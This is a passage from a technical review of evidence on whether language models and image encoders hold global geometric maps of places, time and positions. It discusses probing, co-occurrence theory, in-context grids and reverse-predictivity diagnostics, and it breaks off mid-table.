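He also reports several results that favour the language models. Llama-2-7B beats GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41 in R², and still beats it when its activations are reduced to GloVe's 300 dimensions. Averaging the model's input embeddings over the whole name only raises the score to that of the static vectors, so most of the gain comes from later processing. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because each one is already tied to a specific place and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

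The language models' advantage is also larger in median error than in R². Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so a model can place most names much more accurately without a higher R².

### Does the model know more than the country?

Barenholtz compared the probes with an "oracle" that receives each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's places in the training set. The oracle's R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the score for any of the language models. Replacing each Llama-2-7B prediction with the average prediction for the true country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 or 0.94.

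These comparisons show that R² is the wrong measure for this question. Because 96% of the variance is between countries, a perfect map could score only 0.04 higher than the oracle. A noisy map would score lower than the oracle, because averaging over a country removes noise. The oracle's high score therefore does not show that Llama-2 represents only countries.

The correlations within countries are more informative. Llama-2-7B's are low, but clearly higher than GloVe's. Within continents the model does much better, with a correlation of 0.80 for latitude, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. However, the oracle reaches 0.92, so much of the model's correlation may come from information about the country. Within centuries, no representation orders historical figures well, and the highest correlation in the main comparison is 0.12.

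Barenholtz then removed country membership from the activations by predicting each activation from a list of country labels and subtracting the prediction. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the activations' variance, but R² fell to 0.01 or less when he trained a new probe on what was left.

This drop would occur whether or not the model had a map. Places in Norway are farther north on average than places in Kenya, so the labels predict each country's average position on any latitude axis, and the subtraction removes it. This leaves only the differences within countries, which make up about 4% of the variance in latitude. For Llama-2-7B, the new probe's correlation with latitude within countries was 0.55, so it could explain about 30% of that variance. Since 30% of 4% is about 0.01, R² should be near zero.

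More importantly, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had mostly fit the differences between countries, so it missed much of the finer information. When Barenholtz also removed everything the GloVe vectors could predict beyond country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the ordering within countries is therefore not linearly predictable from these static vectors.

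The model clearly encodes more than country labels, though features for smaller regions could also produce this ordering. To test for a shared north–south axis, one could train the probe to order places within some countries and test whether it correctly orders places within others.

### Why the two held-out tests seem to disagree

Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes did clearly better than chance on countries left out of the probes' training data. Barenholtz left out whole continents and found that probes on every representation did worse than predicting the overall mean. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits.

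Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. When an experimenter leaves a whole group out of the training data, a probe that just predicts the training mean has a negative R², not zero. Suppose half of all places are at longitude 0 and half at longitude 10. If either half is left out, the training mean is the longitude of the other half, so every prediction is off by 10. The mean squared error is 100, compared with 25 for predicting the overall mean of 5, so R² is 1 − 100/25 = −3.

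Similarly, when a continent is held out, always predicting the training mean would give an R² of about −0.7 for longitude. This estimate uses Barenholtz's count of places in each continent and rough central longitudes of 20°E for Africa, 85°W for the Americas, 90°E for Asia, 10°E for Europe and 145°E for Oceania. Llama-2-7B scored −0.64, so the probe had almost no usable information about the longitude of a missing continent, but its predictions were not systematically in the wrong direction. GloVe and Word2Vec scored lower, at −0.89 and −0.94. For latitude, the same kind of estimate gives about −0.35, so Llama-2-7B did slightly better than predicting the mean.

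Proximity error is much more lenient. Suppose a probe could detect only which continent a place is in, and put it at the position of a random place on that continent. If all the other predictions were correct, about half of the continent's places would be closer to the target than the prediction. With Barenholtz's counts, the average proximity error would be about 0.12. This is lower than the 0.164 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for missing countries, so detecting the continent could be enough to explain their result.

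The size and position of the missing group matter too. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training set, so the probe can place it by interpolation or with a regional feature. Without the Americas, the training set contains almost nothing more than 30 degrees west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate a long way.

Barenholtz's probes for historical figures did much worse when the left-out years had training data on only one side. He divided the years of death into five blocks with equal numbers of people and left each block out of training in turn. For the three middle blocks, the median error for Llama-2-7B was between 97 and 133 years, about the same as the 101 years on a random split. For the earliest and latest blocks, it was 509 and 337 years. Gurnee and Tegmark left out single centuries, nearly all of which had training data on both sides, so it makes sense that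 they saw hardly any loss.

Finally, R² measures absolute position, so a continent left out of the probe's training data could keep its internal layout and still have a very poor R² if the probe shifted the whole continent. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that held-out countries lie in the right direction, so the two sets of results are compatible. Linear probes on Llama-2 can place a held-out country roughly among its neighbours, but they cannot place a held-out continent without nearby training examples.

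### Does the model use this information?

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to answer this by editing activations in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They first compared the distances between countries' activations with the geographic distances between the countries. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, which is weak support for a map-like geometry. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they also found that nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones.

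They then adjusted GPT-Neo's layer 12 activation for a city over 80 steps so that the probe's prediction moved toward the city's true location. This raised the model's accuracy at naming the city's country by 0.0018. Adjusting the activation in the opposite direction lowered accuracy by about 0.50. In another experiment, they moved Tokyo's activation toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires and fed the result to a country classifier trained on the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer.

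Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny improvement to the model already being close to its best. The procedure may also explain the contrast. With a linear probe and squared error, the size of each step depends on the current error, so steps toward the true location get smaller and steps away from it get larger. Eighty steps away can push an activation far outside its normal range, where almost any model would fail. A suitable control would push the activation equally far in a random direction.

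The Tokyo experiment is more convincing, because the scores changed in a geographically sensible way. But a probe made of country features would have the same effect, since moving toward Buenos Aires would also strengthen the "Argentina" feature. To test for coordinates, researchers could ask, for example, which of two towns in the same country is farther north, since country labels don't contain that information.

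*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* provides better evidence that models use graded quantities. For every numeric property and model tested, interventions along single directions had fine-grained effects on the numbers the models gave. This supports the idea that models have a usable scale, but not that they have a map relating any two places.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, studied how Gemma 2 2B processes distances between places. They gave the model prompts saying that a British town is a certain number of miles from "the city of", then inserted activations from prompts that said "near" instead. Replacing early-layer activations at the last word of the number moved the model's predictions strongly toward those for "near", especially for distances of several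 hundred miles. The model therefore responds to the stated distance, but these preliminary results don't show whether it compares that distance with stored positions.

### What models do with coordinates

Models' behaviour is another kind of evidence. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools or step-by-step reasoning. In one task, the models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates. They identified the right country in 59 to 97% of cases and the right state or province in 26 to 73%, but the right city in only 1 to 23%. Of the answers that named the wrong city, 80.4% still named the right country.

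One would expect this from knowledge that gets less reliable at finer scales. However, the benchmark is strict about cities because it gives no credit for naming a neighboring town.

Truong and colleagues argue that the models have not simply memorized a database. Adding random errors of up to a kilometre to the coordinates barely changed the scores. Given a city's name and one coordinate, the models supplied the other to within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average. Both results count against exact lookup, but one-kilometre errors would also barely change the scores if the models had memorized a rough table of regions.

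Models wrongly placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is almost two degrees farther north. On a set of 22 questions designed to expose such biases, supplying the coordinates raised accuracy on questions of this type from 70% to 100%. The models could compare two latitudes in the prompt, but did not reliably retrieve and compare them from the names alone. This suggests that country membership can override finer knowledge of where cities are. It doesn't prove that the models have no map, since people make similar mistakes about cities in different countries.

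Models can be much more precise about individual sites. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the coordinates of a site in Austria, and their answers were typically off by about 270 and 320 metres, respectively. But the coordinates of well-known sites appear in many texts, so the models may have memorized them.

Broader coverage is harder to explain by memorization. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* describes asking models whether points on a grid covering the planet were land or water. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere, but a shape began to emerge in a model three times as large. In *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, Willison (2025) reproduces the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better ones. The larger models' answers vary with position across the globe,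 but the prompt supplies the coordinates, so the answers don't show that a model assigns coordinates to a place when it reads the name.

### Newer models

The basic finding extends beyond Llama-2. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained ridge probes on 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and decoded a linear world map from all of them. This replicates the result for held-out cities, a result both sides already accept.

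Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a much less flexible readout on commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They took a few examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one set of vectors from the other, and ranked everything else along the resulting line, without fitting a probe. This recovered meaningful orderings in both time and space. Because the method cannot give each country its own weight, independent country labels would not be enough to produce the geographic ordering. But if neighbouring countries share vocabulary, and so have similar vectors, word associations could still produce it.

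Training on a geographical task can also change how a model arranges locations, but access to coordinates is not enough to produce a map-like arrangement. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned GPT, Qwen and Gemma models to describe places within cities, with locations represented in several ways. GPT-OSS's hidden states for Los Angeles formed coherent regions when the model received a latent representation of location, but not when it received exact latitudes and longitudes as text. Nonlinear probes also often recovered coordinates better from the latent version, even though the text version had received the actual numbers.

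### What each side can claim

Supporters of the map view can argue that Llama-2 encodes location more precisely than by country and uses largely the same directions for cities and landmarks. Static word vectors account for only part of this. Some of the model's neurons track location without any training on coordinates, and some of these neurons affect its predictions.

Sceptics can argue that a high R² on random splits proves very little, because predicting each place's location from its country alone would score higher. No one has shown that a linear probe can correctly place a continent left out of its training data, and experiments that edit activations have not separated the effect of coordinates from that of country membership. The models' mistakes about Toronto and Portland also fit a hierarchy of regions better than a single coordinate system.

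The evidence so far favours something like Gurnee and Tegmark's mesh, with overlapping features for regions of different sizes. The evidence is weakest on whether the network itself relates distant regions to each other or the probe does so when it learns their coordinates.

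## Can global geometry arise from local statistics?

Word co-occurrence and a global map are compatible explanations if the co-occurrence statistics themselves have the shape of a map. Sceptics about maps in language models treat the two as rivals when they point out that static word embeddings, which are trained only on which words appear near each other, contain much of the same geographical information. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out when co-occurrence statistics have this shape.

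### From word counts to coordinates

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.67 if they do so half as often as chance predicts.

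Word2vec, a popular method for learning static embeddings, approximately learns the top eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector assigns a number φ(i) to each word i, and multiplying this list of numbers by M only rescales it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of word i's embedding, √|λ| · φ(i). If the embedding has as many dimensions as there are words and M has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j equals Mᵢⱼ. With fewer dimensions, the embedding keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

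Karkada and colleagues then assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance. For months, this means December and January appear together as often, relative to chance, as June and July. Each row of the month table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, because shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. Each month's coordinates are therefore the values of these waves at that month's place in the year.

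Other statistics would produce a different layout. If M were 1 for two places in the same country and 0 otherwise, places in the same country would have identical vectors and places in different countries would have perpendicular ones, so the vectors would identify only each place's country. The same learning method can produce a map or a set of country labels, depending on whether co-occurrence falls gradually with distance or abruptly at the border.

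In English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months and of years fits the distance assumption well and decays roughly exponentially with distance. The fit is worst around the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they stand out from their neighbours.

### The year as a circle

Let x run from −1 to 1 over the course of a year, and let co-occurrence decay as exp(−distance/s). For many evenly spaced dates, the coordinates are, up to a common factor,

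a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …

where aₙ = √(2s/(1 + s²k²)) and k = πn. With s = 1, the first amplitude is √(2/(1 + 9.87)), or 0.43. The table gives the first three, along with how much each pair of waves separates two dates.

| n | k | Amplitude | Separation of dates one month apart | Separation of dates six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
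| 3 | 9.42 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The first pair of waves traces a circle once a year. The second and third pairs trace smaller circles two and three times a year. The first circle contributes most of the distance between opposite seasons, while all three contribute about equally to the distance between neighbouring months. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a circle, and adding the third component bends it into a saddle.

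Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In the static embeddings, "May" was off the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded once the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

### Reading a year from waves

Historical years form a line with two ends, but their coordinates are still waves. With s = 1, the slowest is proportional to sin(2.03x). If x covers the years 1900 to 2020, this coordinate rises until about 2006 and then falls slightly, so 1993 and 2020 have the same value. A linear probe that used only this coordinate would still have an R² of 0.95. The second coordinate is symmetric around 1960 and does not help to tell early years from late ones, but the third raises R² to 0.99. (These figures assume evenly spread years and no noise.)

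Decoding the position on a circle takes more waves, because the position jumps from 1 back to −1 where the year ends. A probe can build it up from the sines:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

R² is 0.61 with one sine, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. The amplitudes in the embedding shrink at almost the same rate as the terms of this series, so the probe's weights on the first three sines are nearly equal in size (1.48, −1.43 and 1.42).

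Karkada and colleagues prove that, for concepts that wrap around, the share of variance a probe leaves unexplained falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of top principal components the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions the concept has. On a map, where D = 2, halving that share could take four times as many components. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that R² for places rose only slowly as they added components.

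They also tested probes on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training on 60 years and testing on the rest. The training error fell with each added component, as the theory predicts. At 60 components, where the probe could fit any labels, the training error reached zero and the test error rose sharply. A ridge penalty removed this peak in test error.

### A curved map

When the dot products of the word vectors equal M, the distance between two years a gap Δ apart follows from

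‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ = 2 − 2 exp(−Δ/s)

On the 1900–2020 timeline with s = 1, pairs of years separated by 6, 60 and 120 years lie at distances of 0.44, 1.12 and 1.32. The last pair is only three times as far apart as the first, compared with 20 times on a straight timeline. The line must bend to keep distant years this close together, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Places similarly lie on a curved sheet. These curved shapes are still global structure, because a single rule gives the distance between any two items.

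Because of curvature, a probe can fail outside its training range even when one global layout covers the whole range. For example, a probe that uses only the slowest wave and is trained on the years 1930 to 1990 would be accurate to within about two years over that period, but it would predict 1989 for the year 2020. Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of training and on the earliest and latest historical figures, but these failures are weaker evidence against a global layout than they seem.

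The evidence for curved sheets is weaker than the evidence for circles and lines. Karkada and colleagues calculated which patterns the 48 contiguous American states should produce if co-occurrence depended only on distance. The largest patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar ones appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. However, the researchers compared the patterns and chose the decay rate by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component because it mostly marked states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

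### Months without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. The abstract describes removing all such sentences, but they actually edited the statistics, setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months so that all the month–month entries of M became zero. An embedding that reproduced these entries exactly would contain no information about which months are close. But with only 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

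The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so months from the same season end up with similar vectors. To explain why this is enough, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

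P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero. If two words are independent once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between their peak seasons. The distance assumption thus follows from the model.

The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words. The twelve months fill only 144 entries of the matrix, however large the vocabulary is. When N is large, erasing those entries barely changes the top eigenvectors, so the circle remains.

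Two smaller experiments support this explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months after the same edit, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle thus arises from many local associations together.

The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Even for these, real co-occurrence matrices have many negative eigenvalues, and the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Language model activations also have structure that the theory omits. For example, Gemma 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

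### Graphs learned one link at a time

Text about months contains many indirect clues, but with an artificial graph researchers can control exactly which links a network is trained on. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Each basic training example had a node as the input and one of its neighbours as the target.

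A network can memorize such links in two ways. In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W is a lookup table, so that the score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) is high only if u and v are linked. In geometric memory, the network arranges the vectors so that Φ(u)·Φ(v) reflects how close the nodes are, even when they are several links apart.

Transformers trained only on single links developed geometric memory. The vector for the last node of a path was closer to the first node of that path than to those of other paths. This arrangement was also useful in another experiment, where researchers trained networks on three quarters of the paths to name the first node when given the last. The networks could do the same for the remaining paths, with accuracy as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. A network using a lookup table would have had to follow as many as ten links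 in a row.

It is not obvious why the networks learned a geometry. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because on small graphs the same networks could store the links as a lookup table when the researchers froze the node vectors. Ease of learning doesn't explain it either, because the geometry took about 100 training steps to form, while a lookup table took two.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the question open for transformers. In a simpler two-layer model, they trace the geometry to a bias toward top eigenvectors, this time those of the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes. Raising A to the power ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two nodes. The resulting matrix has the same eigenvectors as A, with each eigenvalue raised to the power ℓ. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 1 become 32 and 1 after five steps, so the top eigenvectors contain most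 of the long-range information.

However, the large graphs are limited evidence for maps, because a cluster of vectors for each path represents group membership. The networks learned the groups from single links, which a lookup table does not do, but the paths in the graph have no order to learn. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that pictures of embeddings can show that a geometry exists but not how global it is. They also describe cases in which a network's output scores do not reflect distances of several links, although a probe could still extract those distances from the top directions.

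### Grids that appear within a prompt

A global layout can even appear without any change to a model's weights. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a random walk on this grid, a long list in which each word is next to the previous word on the grid. They averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. With enough context, the first two principal components of these averages showed the grid.

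To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. They concluded that the reorganization allows the model to perform the task. When they placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two components kept the usual weekly circle and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

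A reply from 2026, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, copy information about each word into the next position. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so a word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. The reply demonstrates the effect with 16 random vectors. Adding the average of its neighbours to each vector once was enough to make the grid appear in the first two components.

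Global geometry can arise in a ring of ten words if each word starts with a random vector and we add the average of its two neighbours' vectors to it. Any pattern of values around the ring is a sum of waves, and this mixing multiplies a wave with n cycles by 1 + cos(36n°). The factor is 1.81 for one cycle, 0.19 for four and zero for five, where neighbours have opposite values. Random vectors contain all these waves in about equal strength, so the two one-cycle waves account for about 22% of the variance before mixing. They account for about 60% afterwards, and plotting them against each other gives the ring. These slow waves dominate because mixing has made neighbours similar, and slow patterns dominate in word embeddings for the same reason.

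Experiments on Llama support this account. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads destroyed the grid and lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt, lowered accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Disabling 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to 0.85. So the model can find valid next words by looking up earlier word pairs, without using a grid, and a visible grid is not enough for good predictions.

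When "math" follows "plane", its activation tends to lie between the two words' averages, so each activation mostly reflects one link of the grid. Averaging a word's activations then combines these links into its full neighbourhood. But mixing in the previous word does not by itself explain why the grid appears so late in the prompt, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model is copying by giving it random walks on a six-by-six grid, followed by a five-token walk that is new to the model. With a long context, the model still distinguished neighbours from non-neighbours. This rules out copying the whole test walk, but the model could still be recalling single pairs, since the grid has only 120 possible steps and a walk of 1,024 tokens takes each of them eight or nine times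 on average.

### Can the model use the grid?

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a task that recalling pairs cannot solve. After the random walk, the prompt gave word pairs that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and then a new word to which the model had to apply the rule. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time.

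Even this may overstate how much the models used the grid. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs contain 12 of the 16 words and the question contains another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert". The 2025 reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

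Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models can learn to use the grid from worked examples. Putting up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own random walk and placement of the words, improved accuracy in nine models from seven families.

Their linear probe maps activations to a low-dimensional space (a plane for an ordinary grid) and predicts from the distances there whether two words are neighbours. The probe's AUROC and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed as they added examples. But the grid moved to nearly perpendicular directions, so probes trained on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them. Erasing the probe's directions also did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, when the prompt contained solved examples.

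This is good evidence that models can use such a grid, although the control does not cover other directions that matter for the task. It also shows that a probe's score can stay the same while a model's use of the decoded structure increases.

### What a match with static embeddings shows

Barenholtz's static article vectors matched Pythia's R² for coordinates. This is evidence about where any map-like structure in Pythia comes from, but it doesn't settle whether Pythia has a map. Concluding that it has none would require assuming that static embeddings have none either, and Karkada and colleagues show that static embeddings can have a global layout whenever co-occurrence depends on distance. If a language model and a static embedding both had such a layout, their probe scores might well match.

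The match also does not show that there is a map. If co-occurrence depended only on the country, both the embedding and the language model could learn country labels, and their scores could match just as well. Barenholtz's static vectors ordered places within countries only weakly, which suggests that distance is not the only influence on co-occurrence in his data. A better test would compare activations directly to see if two towns 200 kilometres apart are about as similar when a border separates them as when it does not.

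## Does the decoded variable dominate the representation?

The part of an activation that a latitude probe does not use could be a little noise or nearly everything the network computes about a city. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three ways to find out which, and apply them to image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector.

### A flat picture and a curved one

Suppose a set of images differs only in the horizontal and vertical position of a ball. If the representation is flat, the activations lie close to a plane, and moving the ball steadily in one direction moves the activation in a straight line across it. If the representation is curved, the activations lie on a surface that bends through many dimensions. A linear probe can still recover the ball's position, as it can from random features, but a weighted sum of the activations could also recover many other quantities,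 and most of the variance in the activations is not linear in position.

Kutluozen and colleagues turn the flat picture into a definition. Let z list the variables of interest, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A network f is a linear world model of z with residual level σ² if

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

where ε is uncorrelated with z and has an average squared length of at most σ²‖W‖². The matrix W has one direction per variable, μ is the average activation, and ε is everything else. Since ‖W‖² is the variance that the variables account for, σ² limits the ratio of leftover variance to explained variance. At σ² = 0.25, for example, the variables account for at least 80% of the total. Almost any network meets the definition if σ² is large enough, so it describes a scale rather than a yes-or-no property.

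### Running the probe backwards

Reverse predictivity, the share of the activations' variance that the variables predict linearly, measures where a network falls on this scale. Pooled over all coordinates, it is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Suppose a network gives each city an activation with 20 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The first is latitude, and the other 19 are unrelated to it. A probe that reads the first coordinate predicts latitude with an R² of 1. Latitude predicts the first coordinate perfectly and the others not at all, so it explains 1/20 of the activation's total variance, which is a reverse R² of 0.05.

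A low value may be the best that any single variable could do, because one variable can account for variance along only one direction. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that reverse R² can't exceed the ceiling

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components, largest first, and r is the number of linearly independent variables in z. In the example, the ceiling is also 0.05, so latitude takes all of the share open to it. If one of the unrelated coordinates had a variance of 10 and there were nine others with a variance of 1, reverse R² would still be 0.05, but the ceiling would be 0.5.

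Now suppose the network stores only country labels. There are 21 countries with equally many cities, each country has its own coordinate, and the target is the average latitude of a city's country. A probe recovers the target perfectly. The labels vary equally in 20 directions and the target occupies one of them, so reverse R² is again 0.05, and so is the ceiling. A network with a real latitude axis and a network with a list of countries therefore get identical scores, because the scores measure how much variance a variable accounts for, not whether one rule holds across all groups. A held-out-group test would separate the two networks.

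### Leading directions and new conditions

Spectral concentration asks whether the variables line up with the directions along which the activations vary most:

SC = (1/r) × (ρ₁² + … + ρ_r²)

Here ρᵢ² is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component that a linear function of z explains. Each of the r leading components counts equally, regardless of its variance. If a city's fame determined the leading component and latitude the next one, latitude's spectral concentration would be zero.

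The last of the three diagnostics is a cross-condition test, similar to the one Bernardi and colleagues used on monkeys. The researcher trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another. Only this diagnostic gives direct evidence about whether the two styles share a direction.

Kutluozen and colleagues present all three as necessary conditions for a linear world model of the chosen variables, so low scores rule out such a model, but high scores don't establish one.

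### A simulation with known variables

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained the two-layer network from the earlier simulation to report both variables through a linear readout. As before, the two variables pass through 256 random waves into the network. They trained it with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The table gives the results for networks 1,024 units wide.

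| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the top two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | about 80% |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |

An ordinary probe does not distinguish the three networks. But the activations of the network trained with weight decay form a nearly flat copy of the original square, while those of the random network form a saddle.

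Kutluozen and colleagues offer a reason for the effect of weight decay. If a variable has a standard deviation of 0.1 along its direction, the readout needs a weight of 10 to scale it up to a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty grows with the square of the weight. Moving the variable to a direction with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the squared weight from 100 to 1. This explanation is plausible, but the penalty applied to every weight in the network, so it may also have worked by shrinking whatever the readout did not use.

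The random network's reverse R² was 0.2, close to the 0.25 of its input waves. Even random layers can therefore inherit some alignment from their input. The other diagnostics separated the networks less well at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for random weights, and a probe trained near the centre of the square transferred fairly well to its edges.

### Positions in a drawn scene

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues created SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layouts appear in an underwater style and a Wild West style, with 10,000 images in each. The variables are the 12 numbers that give the six figures' positions. The main encoder was DINOv3-B/16, trained on unlabeled images.

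| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, tested in the same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, tested in the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

(The correlations are between predicted and true positions. They come from the average of the encoder's vectors for small patches of the image, and the other rows from its single summary vector.)

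The forward score for random weights depends heavily on the ridge penalty, and rises to 0.66 when the penalty is chosen by cross-validation. The reverse scores hardly change. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 has much more position-related variance than an untrained network but far less than a linear world model.

The paper's control with raw pixels weakens the comparison with random weights. Images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels gave a forward R² of 0.995, a reverse R² of 0.17, and a share of the ceiling of 0.42. The pretrained encoder's values were 0.91, 0.19 and 0.31, with tuned penalties and averaged over both styles. On these measures, the encoder does about as well as its input, and the untrained network does much worse. A large gap between trained and untrained networks therefore doesn't show that the trained encoder arranges images by position more than the raw pixels do.

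The case for learned structure depends more on transfer. Pretraining raised the correlation by about 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles, which Kutluozen and colleagues consider their strongest evidence that the encoder has directions for position that do not depend on style. But the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. R² across styles was −58.8 because the activations have a different scale in each style. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the target images, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. The styles therefore only partly share the directions for position.

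Transfer also varied between encoders. In CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, the cross-style correlation was 0.34 after pretraining and 0.31 with random weights. In ResNet-50, it was 0.27 after pretraining and 0.46 with random weights.

The test also covers only one kind of sharing. Each figure moves within its own lane and has its own probes, so the results don't show whether the encoder uses the same left–right direction for people and dolphins. In an earlier version of the benchmark, where two faces could appear anywhere in the picture, no probe for a property of either face had an R² above about 0.45.

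Probe accuracy can rise while the decoded variable becomes less dominant. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Position is easier to decode from the larger models, but it explains a smaller share of the variation in their representations.

### When random networks score higher

Four other image sets gave mixed results. dSprites, MPI3D and 3D Shapes contain computer-drawn images of a single object against a plain background, and the variables include the object's position, size and colour. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Each cell below gives DINOv3-B/16's score after pretraining, then with random weights.

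| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
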